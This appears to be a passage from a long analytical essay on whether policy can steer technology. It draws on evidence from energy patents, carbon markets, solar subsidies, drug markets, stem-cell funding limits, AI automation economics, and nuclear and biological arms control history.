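In *No True Scotland*, Maas answers that this rules out inconvenient evidence by definition. Historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, only choices about mining mattered, but if it was the spread of ideas, the printing press mattered more. Until they agree, nobody can tell which earlier technologies were side branches. He adds that the historical record over-represents whatever survives. In the second century, the Kushan Empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were reportedly at least 400 feet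 tall. Lightning burned them down, and hardly anyone remembers them.

Maas is right that premodern cases should count, but that doesn't settle how much weight they deserve. Cahokia had no rivals with telegraphs, whereas a modern state that gave up writing wouldn't last long. If determinists reply that only industrial societies count, they must also exclude the Aztecs, the blowguns and Troeng's 53 innovations, which are their best evidence for convergence between civilisations. The industrial countries that remain trade with, spy on and copy one another, so they amount to a single history instead of many independent ones.

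## Measured effects of prices, funding and rules on inventors

Economists have only one industrial history to study, but within it they can compare inventors affected by a tax, grant or rule with those who were not. Most of this work builds on the theory of directed technical change, which holds that inventors work on whatever prices, market size and policy make profitable. Much of the evidence concerns energy, because governments have tried for decades to move inventors away from fossil fuels.

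### Why a temporary push can be enough

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard model. In it, an economy produces everything from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power, and both inputs require workers and machines. Each year every scientist chooses the clean or the dirty sector and tries to improve one of its machines. A scientist who succeeds raises that machine's quality by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from that machine for a year.

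Three things determine which sector pays scientists better:

- Machine quality. The same percentage improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a bad one, which favours the advanced sector.
- Market size. A sector with more workers buys more machines. When the inputs are substitutes, this also favours the advanced sector.
- Price. The backward sector's output is scarcer and sells for more, which favours the backward sector.

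The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch. If ε is 4, a 1% rise in the price of dirty power relative to clean power makes buyers use about 4% more clean power relative to dirty. When buyers switch this easily, a backward sector can't charge much more than its rival, so the price effect is too weak to attract scientists. If both sectors are equally easy to improve, clean research pays roughly this many times as much as dirty research:

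(*A*<sub>c</sub>/*A*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>(1 − α)(ε − 1)</sup>

Here *A*<sub>c</sub> and *A*<sub>d</sub> are the average quality of clean and dirty machines, and α is the machines' share in production. If α is one third and ε is 4, the exponent is 2. If clean machines are also half as good as dirty ones, clean research pays about a quarter as much, so every scientist works on dirty machines and the gap in quality widens.

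Suppose the government subsidises the profits from clean research, and machines improve by 5% a year only in the sector where the scientists work. A subsidy that multiplies those profits by a little over 4.2 moves every scientist to solar. After 15 years, solar machines are slightly ahead of coal machines, and the forces that used to keep scientists in coal now keep them in solar, so the government can end the subsidy. A tax on profits from dirty research would have the same effect.

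Delay is expensive because a government that waits ten years has to multiply profits by about 11 for 25 years. This resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, except that the momentum eventually helps the government.

The result depends heavily on ε. With the same numbers otherwise, and a subsidy that lasts as long as it needs to, the model gives these long-run outcomes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research after the subsidy ends | Dirty output in the long run |
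|---|---|---|
| 4 (close substitutes) | Stays clean | Falls about 8% a year |
| 1.2 (weak substitutes) | Stays clean | Grows about 1% a year |
| 0.5 (complements) | Splits between the two | Grows about 2.5% a year |

When clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, better clean machines make the whole economy richer, and a richer economy buys more of the dirty input too. Even after the government has redirected research, it still needs permanent regulation to limit pollution. The problem is worse when the inputs are complements, because the economy needs both together. Scientists then work on whichever machines lag behind, with or without a past subsidy, and only an end to growth stops the pollution.

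Acemoglu and colleagues think close substitution is the realistic case for energy, provided that people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. They recommend a carbon tax to cut current emissions and a subsidy to redirect research, since a tax alone would have to be needlessly high to do both. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that regulation in rich countries alone may avert a global disaster if the substitutes are close enough. This partly answers the leakage problem, because a clean technology that has become cheap can win customers in countries without the regulation.

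### What energy prices did to patents

The oil crises of the 1970s were an early test of whether prices affect what inventors work on. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, manufacturers had been making air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, but made them more efficient after oil prices jumped. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) looked for the same response in American patents from 1970 to 1994. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975.

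Across eleven energy technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5%, and more than half of the effect came within five years. In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) explains that he measured energy patents as a share of all patents so that a general boom in patenting wouldn't look like a response to energy prices. In related work, he attributed about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise to new inventions, and the rest to people using less energy with the technology they had.

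An earlier draft, Popp (1999), suggests that part of the burst in patenting came from inventors who already knew how to build solar and other alternative technologies and patented them once high prices made them worth selling. Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices rose until 1981. Popp attributes the early decline to the easy discoveries running out, and supports this with evidence that later patents were less useful to subsequent inventors.

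This is a problem for the Acemoglu model, in which each success makes the next one more valuable indefinitely. If the clean sector runs out of good ideas, a temporary subsidy may end before clean technology has overtaken dirty technology. But the dirty sector can run out of good ideas too, and then the market shifts some research toward clean technology by itself.

The main weakness of Popp's study is that it covers one country with one history of oil prices, so other events in 1974 could have affected the result. Car companies allow a better comparison because fuel taxes differ between countries and each company sells more in some countries than in others. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) therefore compares firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

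The 2012 working paper by Aghion and colleagues covers 3,423 firms and individual inventors, with patents up to 2005. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. A 10% higher fuel price went with about 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6% fewer for combustion engines, so the direction of research changed, not just the total amount.

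They also found path dependence. A firm with 10% more past clean patents produced about 3% more new ones, and a firm with 10% more past combustion-engine patents produced about 5.6% more of those. In their simulations, clean patents overtook dirty ones only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40% price rise brought this forward to 2020. The same rise had much less effect when they removed the influence of past patents, which supports the idea that this influence can multiply the effect of a policy.

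The result for clean patents is somewhat fragile. One alternative statistical method gave no significant effect, though Aghion and colleagues have reasons to distrust that method. Patent counts also don't measure whether people will buy the resulting cars.

Wars have also changed prices independently of anything inventors did. Aghion and colleagues cite Walker Hanlon's work on the American Civil War, when the Union blockade cut off Britain's supply of American cotton. British inventors responded with machines suited to Indian cotton.

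### Permits and standards

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, requires plants above certain sizes to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. As a result, one firm can be regulated while a similar firm is not. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used these size rules to compare regulated firms with unregulated ones.

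Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. Firms outside the market showed no change, so total low-carbon patenting in Europe rose by only about 1%. Permits cost almost nothing in 2007 and have been far more expensive in recent years, so the study may understate the market's current effect. The comparison is also least informative about the largest emitters, since few unregulated firms resemble them.

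Standards may have had a larger effect in the car industry. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect of emission rules on patents, but their data end in 2005, four years before the European Union adopted binding carbon dioxide limits for new cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-induced innovation in clean technologies*, studied patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that standards robustly drove zero-emission technology and that taxes also contributed.

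Standards can also affect firms they don't regulate. In *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, Gessner used data on who supplies whom and found that existing suppliers worked more on low-emission technology when their customers faced stricter limits. Carmakers also became more likely to add suppliers that already had the expertise. In contrast, Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the carbon market had no effect on firms outside it. The difference may be that carmakers have to buy many of the parts that would make their cars cleaner.

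The design of a rule also affects what people invent. Before 1990, American law required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found plenty of scrubber patents from that period, but they made scrubbers cheaper to run, not better at cleaning, because nobody had a reason to exceed 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, which made every extra tonne removed worth money. Inventors then produced fewer scrubber patents, so the older rule would look better if judged by patent counts alone. But removal rates improved, and in 1995 power companies installed eleven new scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

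Direct research funding is harder to assess. Popp estimated in a 1999 draft that the American government had to spend over $100 million on energy research to produce one additional private patent, whereas the average patent took about $1 million of research spending. That comparison may understate the value of the funding, because after 1981 the government deliberately funded early, risky research that might take decades to lead to patents. Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies had an effect on patents for fuel-saving improvements to combustion engines, but found no effect on patents for electric and other clean cars. Most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency, which may explain the difference.

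### Paying for a market

Governments can also steer inventors by enlarging the market for particular inventions. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested the effect of market size on new medicines in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the American baby boomers aged, the market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for those that young people take. Drug companies hadn't caused this change and could foresee it years ahead. Acemoglu and Linn combined drug approvals since 1970 with data on which age groups use each type of drug, and found that a 1% larger potential market led to 4% to 6% more new drugs.

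That response is suspiciously large. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), using newer data and methods, estimated an increase of only 0.23%. In these studies, companies develop more drugs when the market grows, but the estimates of how many more differ about twentyfold, which matters a lot to a government deciding how much to spend. Counting drugs also gives a slight variation on an old medicine as much weight as a cure.

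Solar power is the most impressive case of a subsidised market. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the cost of coal power. The world then had roughly one gigawatt of solar capacity. Other countries introduced similar schemes, and Chinese companies built huge factories to supply them. The price of panels fell from roughly $5 a watt in 2000 to around 10 cents at Chinese factories in 2025. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024.

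The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the world's total capacity has doubled. If subsidies caused this, the early ones were especially good value, because going from one gigawatt to two took only one gigawatt of new panels, while the most recent doubling took about a thousand.

The pattern alone doesn't prove that subsidies made panels cheaper, because people also buy more panels when the price falls. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) tried to separate the causes by breaking down the cost of a panel into factors such as the silicon it uses, its efficiency and the size of the factory. They credited policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Todd Gerarden (2023) modelled the competition between manufacturers and found that subsidies increased solar adoption by 49% between 2010 and 2015, not counting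 the effect of the inventions they encouraged. One country's subsidy also increased adoption in others, because manufacturers sell the improved panels everywhere.

Both estimates depend on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without subsidies, but probably no one else would have paid 51 cents for electricity in 2000. Cheap solar would probably have arrived eventually, since satellites and remote buildings already used panels, but German electricity customers seem to have brought it forward by years and perhaps decades.

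Policy still affects when solar gets built, now that it is cheap. China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar projects in June 2025. Developers installed about 93 gigawatts in May to beat the deadline, then about 14 in June. Drago, whose main example of steering is renewable energy, says it produces close to half of all electricity. That is too high for the world as a whole. The research group Ember estimated about a third for the first half of 2025.

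### Withheld funding and hurried research

Withholding government funding from research is a weaker tool than banning it. In one well-studied case, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in August 2001 to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with other money.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the policy's effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted papers that built on the field's main discoveries and compared American with foreign authors. They used RNA interference, another young field of biology, as a control because the policy didn't affect it. American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy, but most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators then made up much of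 the loss.

The restriction therefore delayed the work and changed who did it, but didn't change the field's direction. It was also incomplete. Private donors could still fund the research, other countries continued it, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. The case is good evidence that a partial restriction has a partial effect, but we can't infer much from it about a complete one. The comparison with RNA interference is also imperfect, since two new fields don't necessarily grow at the same speed.

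Competition can affect research without changing its subject. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the same shared database of protein structures in which they had counted independent discoveries. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality. They estimated how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, and found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition and that their structures were finished faster but were lower in quality.

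Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins were simply harder to study by looking at scientists in large public projects, whose careers depended less on publishing first. Those scientists' work showed much less of the pattern, which suggests that hurry caused it. This finding is a real-world counterpart to the race models.

In separate work, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, a much smaller penalty than scientists believed. Journals can reduce the penalty further. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has accepted papers submitted within six months of a rival's publication. Such a rule gives teams less reason to cut corners, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting when they do.

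### AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

If prices and subsidies can move inventors from petrol engines to batteries, they might also move AI developers from systems that replace workers to systems that assist them. Barnett and colleagues deny this. They accept that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited, but they expect systems that replace workers to prevail in the long run.

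Their example is cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a cleaner work faster, but every room still needs a person in it. A robot that cleans by itself removes that limit, so a factory can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

This is a good argument wherever human time is the bottleneck and the customer cares only about the result. It is weaker for work that people want a human to do, such as acting in a play, or where the law requires a person to be responsible. The distinction is also less sharp than the example suggests, because one cleaner who supervises a thousand robots has very powerful assistance, but the other 999 cleaners have lost their jobs.

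Drago replies that assistive AI could become competitive as solar power did. More individuals want help with their work than there are companies that want to automate it, and companies buy slowly, so developers of assistive products could sell more, learn faster and cut costs sooner. He suggests three kinds of product: AI systems that each learn one person's knowledge and work only for that person; cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers; and very capable but narrow tools, like the protein-folding system AlphaFold.

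Drago also thinks the opportunity may be temporary. People can pay for assistance only while they earn money, so if automation eliminates enough jobs first, assistive AI loses its customers. This is a more severe version of the harm from delay in the Acemoglu model. When Drago wrote in 2025, he could point out that autonomous agents worked badly. They have improved a great deal since, so his case now depends more on the learning curve.

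The comparison with solar has a serious weakness. In the Acemoglu model, better coal plants don't improve solar panels, and the model's conclusions hold only if such spillovers are limited. Spillovers in AI are very large, since a better language model improves both the assistant that helps an accountant and the agent that replaces one. A temporary subsidy for assistants might therefore give them no lasting lead, because much of what developers learned would improve the agents too. Policy would have to target what the two don't share, such as training data, product design and the tests developers use to judge success.

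Recent evidence about the current direction of AI is mixed. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks from their jobs. The workers wanted AI to take over 46% of the tasks, often to free up time for other work. When the researchers matched start-ups from the investor Y Combinator to tasks, 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2025 that businesses delegated whole tasks in 77% of their use of its programming interface, compared with about half of the use of its chat application. These figures suggest that business customers pull AI towards replacing workers more than individuals do, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But because the figures only describe what people want and buy, they don't show what would happen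 if prices changed.

Several economists want to change the prices. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that companies automate too much, partly because governments encourage it. They would tax labour and equipment more equally, fund research into tools that make workers more useful, and give workers more say in how employers introduce technology. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% to 33% but equipment and software at about 5%.

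There is some evidence that inventors would respond to lower taxes on labour. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues studied machinery patents and found that a 1% increase in low-skilled workers' wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents. A tax on labour raises employers' costs much as a wage rise does, so cutting it should discourage automation. But this works only while people and machines cost similar amounts. If removing taxes reduced the cost of a worker from $30 an hour to $22, an employer would choose the worker over a machine that costs $25 an hour. If AI could do the job for $2 an hour, the employer would choose AI with or without the tax.

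Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reach a compatible conclusion in *Steering Technological Progress*. In their theory, steering technology towards workers is most valuable when governments are bad at redistributing income. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first because more workers need help, then fall because protecting wages becomes too expensive. Governments should then rely more on redistribution and on directing research towards human well-being instead of jobs. Someone could therefore accept the Mechanize forecast and still favour steering during the transition. But Korinek and Stiglitz can't say when the turning point comes, and a government that steers for too long would give up growth it could have redistributed.

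### Changing the order

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He called for differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, before biological weapons become easy to make, governments could fund vaccines, protective gear and pathogen sensors.

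Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He argues that an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also argues that a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed. Opponents of nuclear power probably stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor without a ban, by making development so expensive that companies lost interest. The solar subsidies did the reverse, creating an economic advantage that hadn't existed. If Nielsen is right, a determinist can't treat a technology's economic advantage as independent of politics.

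His more troubling objection is that people can't agree on which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country, but it also makes it more tempting for that country to strike first, because retaliation would do less damage. Vaccines save lives, but an army planning biological warfare would want to vaccinate its own soldiers first. Some scientists see artificially cooling the planet as a remedy for climate change, while Bostrom's list of things not to develop includes forms of it that a single person could deploy.

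Bostrom's original 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, though he finds it plausible that such systems will prove essential for defence. A government that had followed the paper's list would have spent two decades accelerating the technology that many of the idea's supporters now most want to slow down. Nielsen recommends regular, independent assessments from varied sources.

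He is more confident about where public money is needed. Markets supply safety well when a danger is obvious and threatens the customer. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. Protecting the ozone layer, for example, took a treaty. A subsidy for preventing AI errors that annoy paying users would therefore mostly replace money companies would spend anyway, while research on rare disasters that would hurt everyone has no obvious buyer.

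The measured effects of policy are more encouraging for getting a defence built before a dangerous technology than for prohibiting the technology. Suppose the technology is ten years away and the defence is twelve. If a funding restriction delays the technology by one year and subsidies bring the defence forward by two, the defence arrives a year earlier than the danger. The stem-cell and solar cases make effects of this size plausible, and the technology doesn't have to be stopped permanently. But the delay has to hold in every country that could build the technology, which is much harder to arrange when it is a weapon.

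## Attempts to control weapons technologies

Weapons are the hardest test of whether governance can steer technology, because a state that gives one up may lose a war to a state that keeps it. They are also a good test of premise 4 of the Mechanize argument, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues accept nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing else does what these weapons do, and they count the many countries that built the bomb as evidence for their view.

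Nine of the world's more than 190 countries have nuclear weapons. That could be a failure of control or a remarkable success, depending on how many would have them without efforts to control them.

### Forecasts of a nuclear world

In March 1963, President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) that he was haunted by the feeling that without a treaty to ban nuclear tests, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. His warning assumed there would be no treaty, but that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed one banning all tests except underground ones. The treaty can't have been much of an obstacle to new nuclear powers by itself, since India later tested its first device underground.

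According to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021), the Pentagon had made a less alarming forecast a month earlier. It expected eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve, and thought that cost, lack of military need and fear of the repercussions might deter others. After India's test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more nations had the means and the motive to acquire nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since.

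*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored getting nuclear weapons, including ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Sixteen or seventeen launched a weapons programme (two published summaries of the paper differ), so six or seven of those never got a weapon.

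Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, only South Africa has given them up. It had built six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to end the programme, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. His government may also have wanted to avoid leaving the bombs to a black successor. South Africa took the bombs apart, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991 and admitted in 1993 that it had built them. Inspectors compared the remaining uranium with the production records and found no sign that any was missing. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

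Forecasts of nuclear proliferation were far off. Yusuf (2009) reviewed six decades of them in *Predicting Proliferation* and found that early forecasters focused too much on technology and too little on intent. They expected the bomb to spread among rich industrial countries because those countries could build it, but then China tested one in 1964. Every country that built the bomb had been listed as a suspect, but so had many that never built one. The forecasters had more or less assumed that whoever has the prerequisites for a technology will soon build it. This assumption was a poor guide to individual countries, though it may be true of the world as a whole.

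Alarming forecasts may fail because the forecasters exaggerated, so their failure doesn't prove that governance worked. Crediting governance requires examining what kept these countries from getting the bomb.

### Material, inspectors, allies and sanctions

The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades. The hard part is getting fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and enriching uranium to that level takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, but somebody has to extract it chemically from intensely radioactive waste.

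In the late 1940s, some American officials wanted an international authority to own or control all nuclear material usable in weapons. Governments settled for a system of accounting and inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check records, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. Mark Hibbs, in Squassoni's collection, writes that the agency monitors more than 200 light-water reactors and has never concluded that anyone diverted plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make a bomb. Removing fuel from light-water reactors unnoticed is hard, partly because operators have to shut them down to refuel them.

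Material controls and site inspections reinforce each other. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. If the bomb takes five years to build, the programme has only a 17% chance of finishing undetected. If the state can buy the material and finish in one year, that chance rises to 70%. Export controls can therefore be useful even when they only slow a country down.

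Export controls and inspections both had large gaps at first. India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 using a Canadian reactor and American heavy water supplied for peaceful use. At about the same time, a scientist working for Pakistan stole uranium enrichment designs from a project in the Netherlands. The supplier countries responded by listing items they would export only under inspection and forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq then hid a large enrichment programme from inspectors, who learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept those powers. Nuclear technology also kept spreading because newer nuclear states, among which Yusuf names Pakistan and North Korea, became suppliers.

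Other measures aimed to reduce demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. An American guarantee gave a country like West Germany much of the security its own bomb would have provided, at a lower cost.

The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. South Korea tried to buy a French plutonium extraction plant in the 1970s, but gave up when the United States called the alliance and its economic aid into question. Taiwan stopped its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure, restarted it, and stopped again in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist defected and told the CIA about it.

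### Did the treaty make the difference?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. All other members had to renounce the bomb and accept inspections, and got access to civilian nuclear technology. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

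That record would look good even if the treaty had achieved nothing. In a world of 100 countries, 80 might have no interest in the bomb and join, while the other 20 want it and stay out. If ten of those 20 succeed, half of the outsiders and none of the members have nuclear weapons, although the treaty hasn't changed anybody's plans. The early NPT, which Bunk compares to a "white picket fence", looked rather like this. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had active programmes and declined to join.

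A second article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why it is hard to measure statistically whether the treaty reduces proliferation. Some members never wanted the bomb, some wanted it but joined under pressure, and some joined under one government and regretted it under a later one. Nobody can reliably tell these groups apart, because a country that wants the bomb has every reason to behave like one that doesn't. Researchers also have few cases, and they often disagree about when a secret programme began. Of 13 studies, six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

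In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu published the best attempt so far to test whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on factors they could measure. Then they matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In a given year, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about one sixth as high.

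Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller one could still account for much of the estimated effect, so the study is stronger evidence that the treaty helped than that it cut the risk by five sixths.

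The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives more of the credit to American sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that they work by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In his account, leaders whose countries depend on American trade or protection have not begun programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. That leaves only isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stop their programmes once under way. Sanctions look useless because people judge them by these cases. In Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, he counts nearly a dozen programmes begun between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since.

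That is a large change, and its timing fits, but it fits other explanations as well. Critics of Miller's later book, writing in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, object that suppliers tightened their export controls and the Soviet Union began to cooperate in the same years. South Korea and Taiwan are more helpful than the overall trend, because both depended heavily on the United States and gave way to it.

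Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Miller explains that such programmes attract monitoring, which can expose a weapons project, and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

If the sceptics are right that most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted nuclear weapons, the treaty deserves less credit. But that would also weaken the determinist view that competition dictates which technologies get built, because most of the world's governments would have decided they could do without the most powerful weapon ever made.

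### Two readings of the nuclear record

The nuclear age can be read as evidence that nobody can stop a decisive weapon from being built. Scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the United States had a bomb by July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, five days after American intelligence had repeated its estimate that the most probable date was mid-1953. No great power that built nuclear weapons has given them up.

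The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda attribute the continuing decline entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of usable warheads, those in military stockpiles, is no longer falling. It rose by roughly 130 in the past year to about 9,745, partly because of a new estimate for Russia, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces.

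On the other reading, governments kept the spread of the bomb far below what well-informed people expected. There are nine nuclear states fifty years after Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments also affected whether and when particular countries got the bomb.

Governance failed to prevent nuclear weapons from being built but did much better at limiting who owned them and how their owners used them. Dafoe's theory of military competition fits both results, since the strongest states got the bomb and then had good reason to deny it to everyone else.

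By the test proposed earlier, premise 4 is false if a state expected a quick and overwhelming advantage from a weapon, could have built it, had no close substitute, and held back for decades. West Germany and Japan don't meet this test because they had a close substitute in the protection of American nuclear weapons. Sweden comes closer. It belonged to no alliance, faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic, and had uranium, reactors and a strong aircraft industry. Its military leaders wanted the bomb. The government put off the decision in the late 1950s and signed the NPT in 1968, partly because the bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces and partly because many in the ruling party opposed it. But Swedish planners also expected that the United States would probably help them in a war, so Sweden had a partial substitute.

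Premise 4 therefore holds in a narrow form. No great power without a protector has declined nuclear weapons when it could have had them. For other states, the advantage of having them depended on alliances, treaties and threats, all of which people had created.

### The nuclear regime in 2026

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The review conference in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites.

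Those attacks matter more than the missing document. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspection can reveal enough to make a state easier to attack, so a state may refuse any inspection thorough enough to catch it cheating. Iran's inspected sites were bombed, while North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack. A government comparing the two might conclude that inspection is dangerous. It might also conclude, as the attackers intended, that starting a programme is dangerous.

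New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, also expired in February 2026. It had capped American and Russian long-range forces. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* says that President Trump declined a Russian offer to observe the limits for another year and has threatened to resume nuclear testing. He wants a broader agreement that includes China, whose arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads. China's delegate at the conference said the country had no interest in such talks.

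The expiry also ended the two countries' exchange of data, which researchers had used to count warheads. Yusuf gives an example of what can happen without good information. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. By then the United States was expanding its own missile force to close a gap that didn't exist. Satellites later let each side count the other's silos, which made it possible to negotiate limits on them. Both sides can still count silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

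The treaty has not collapsed. No country has withdrawn since North Korea did, and the next review is due in 2031. Most delegates also resisted an American attempt to delete support for the nuclear test ban from the draft.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans anyone from developing, producing or possessing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so the convention didn't cause that decision. President Nixon's advisers thought such weapons were of limited use to a country with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. They were also cheap, so American research might have helped poorer countries acquire a weapon of mass destruction. The United States was giving up little and hoped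 that other countries would renounce them too.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but outsiders couldn't settle the question until the 1990s, when a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. A senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

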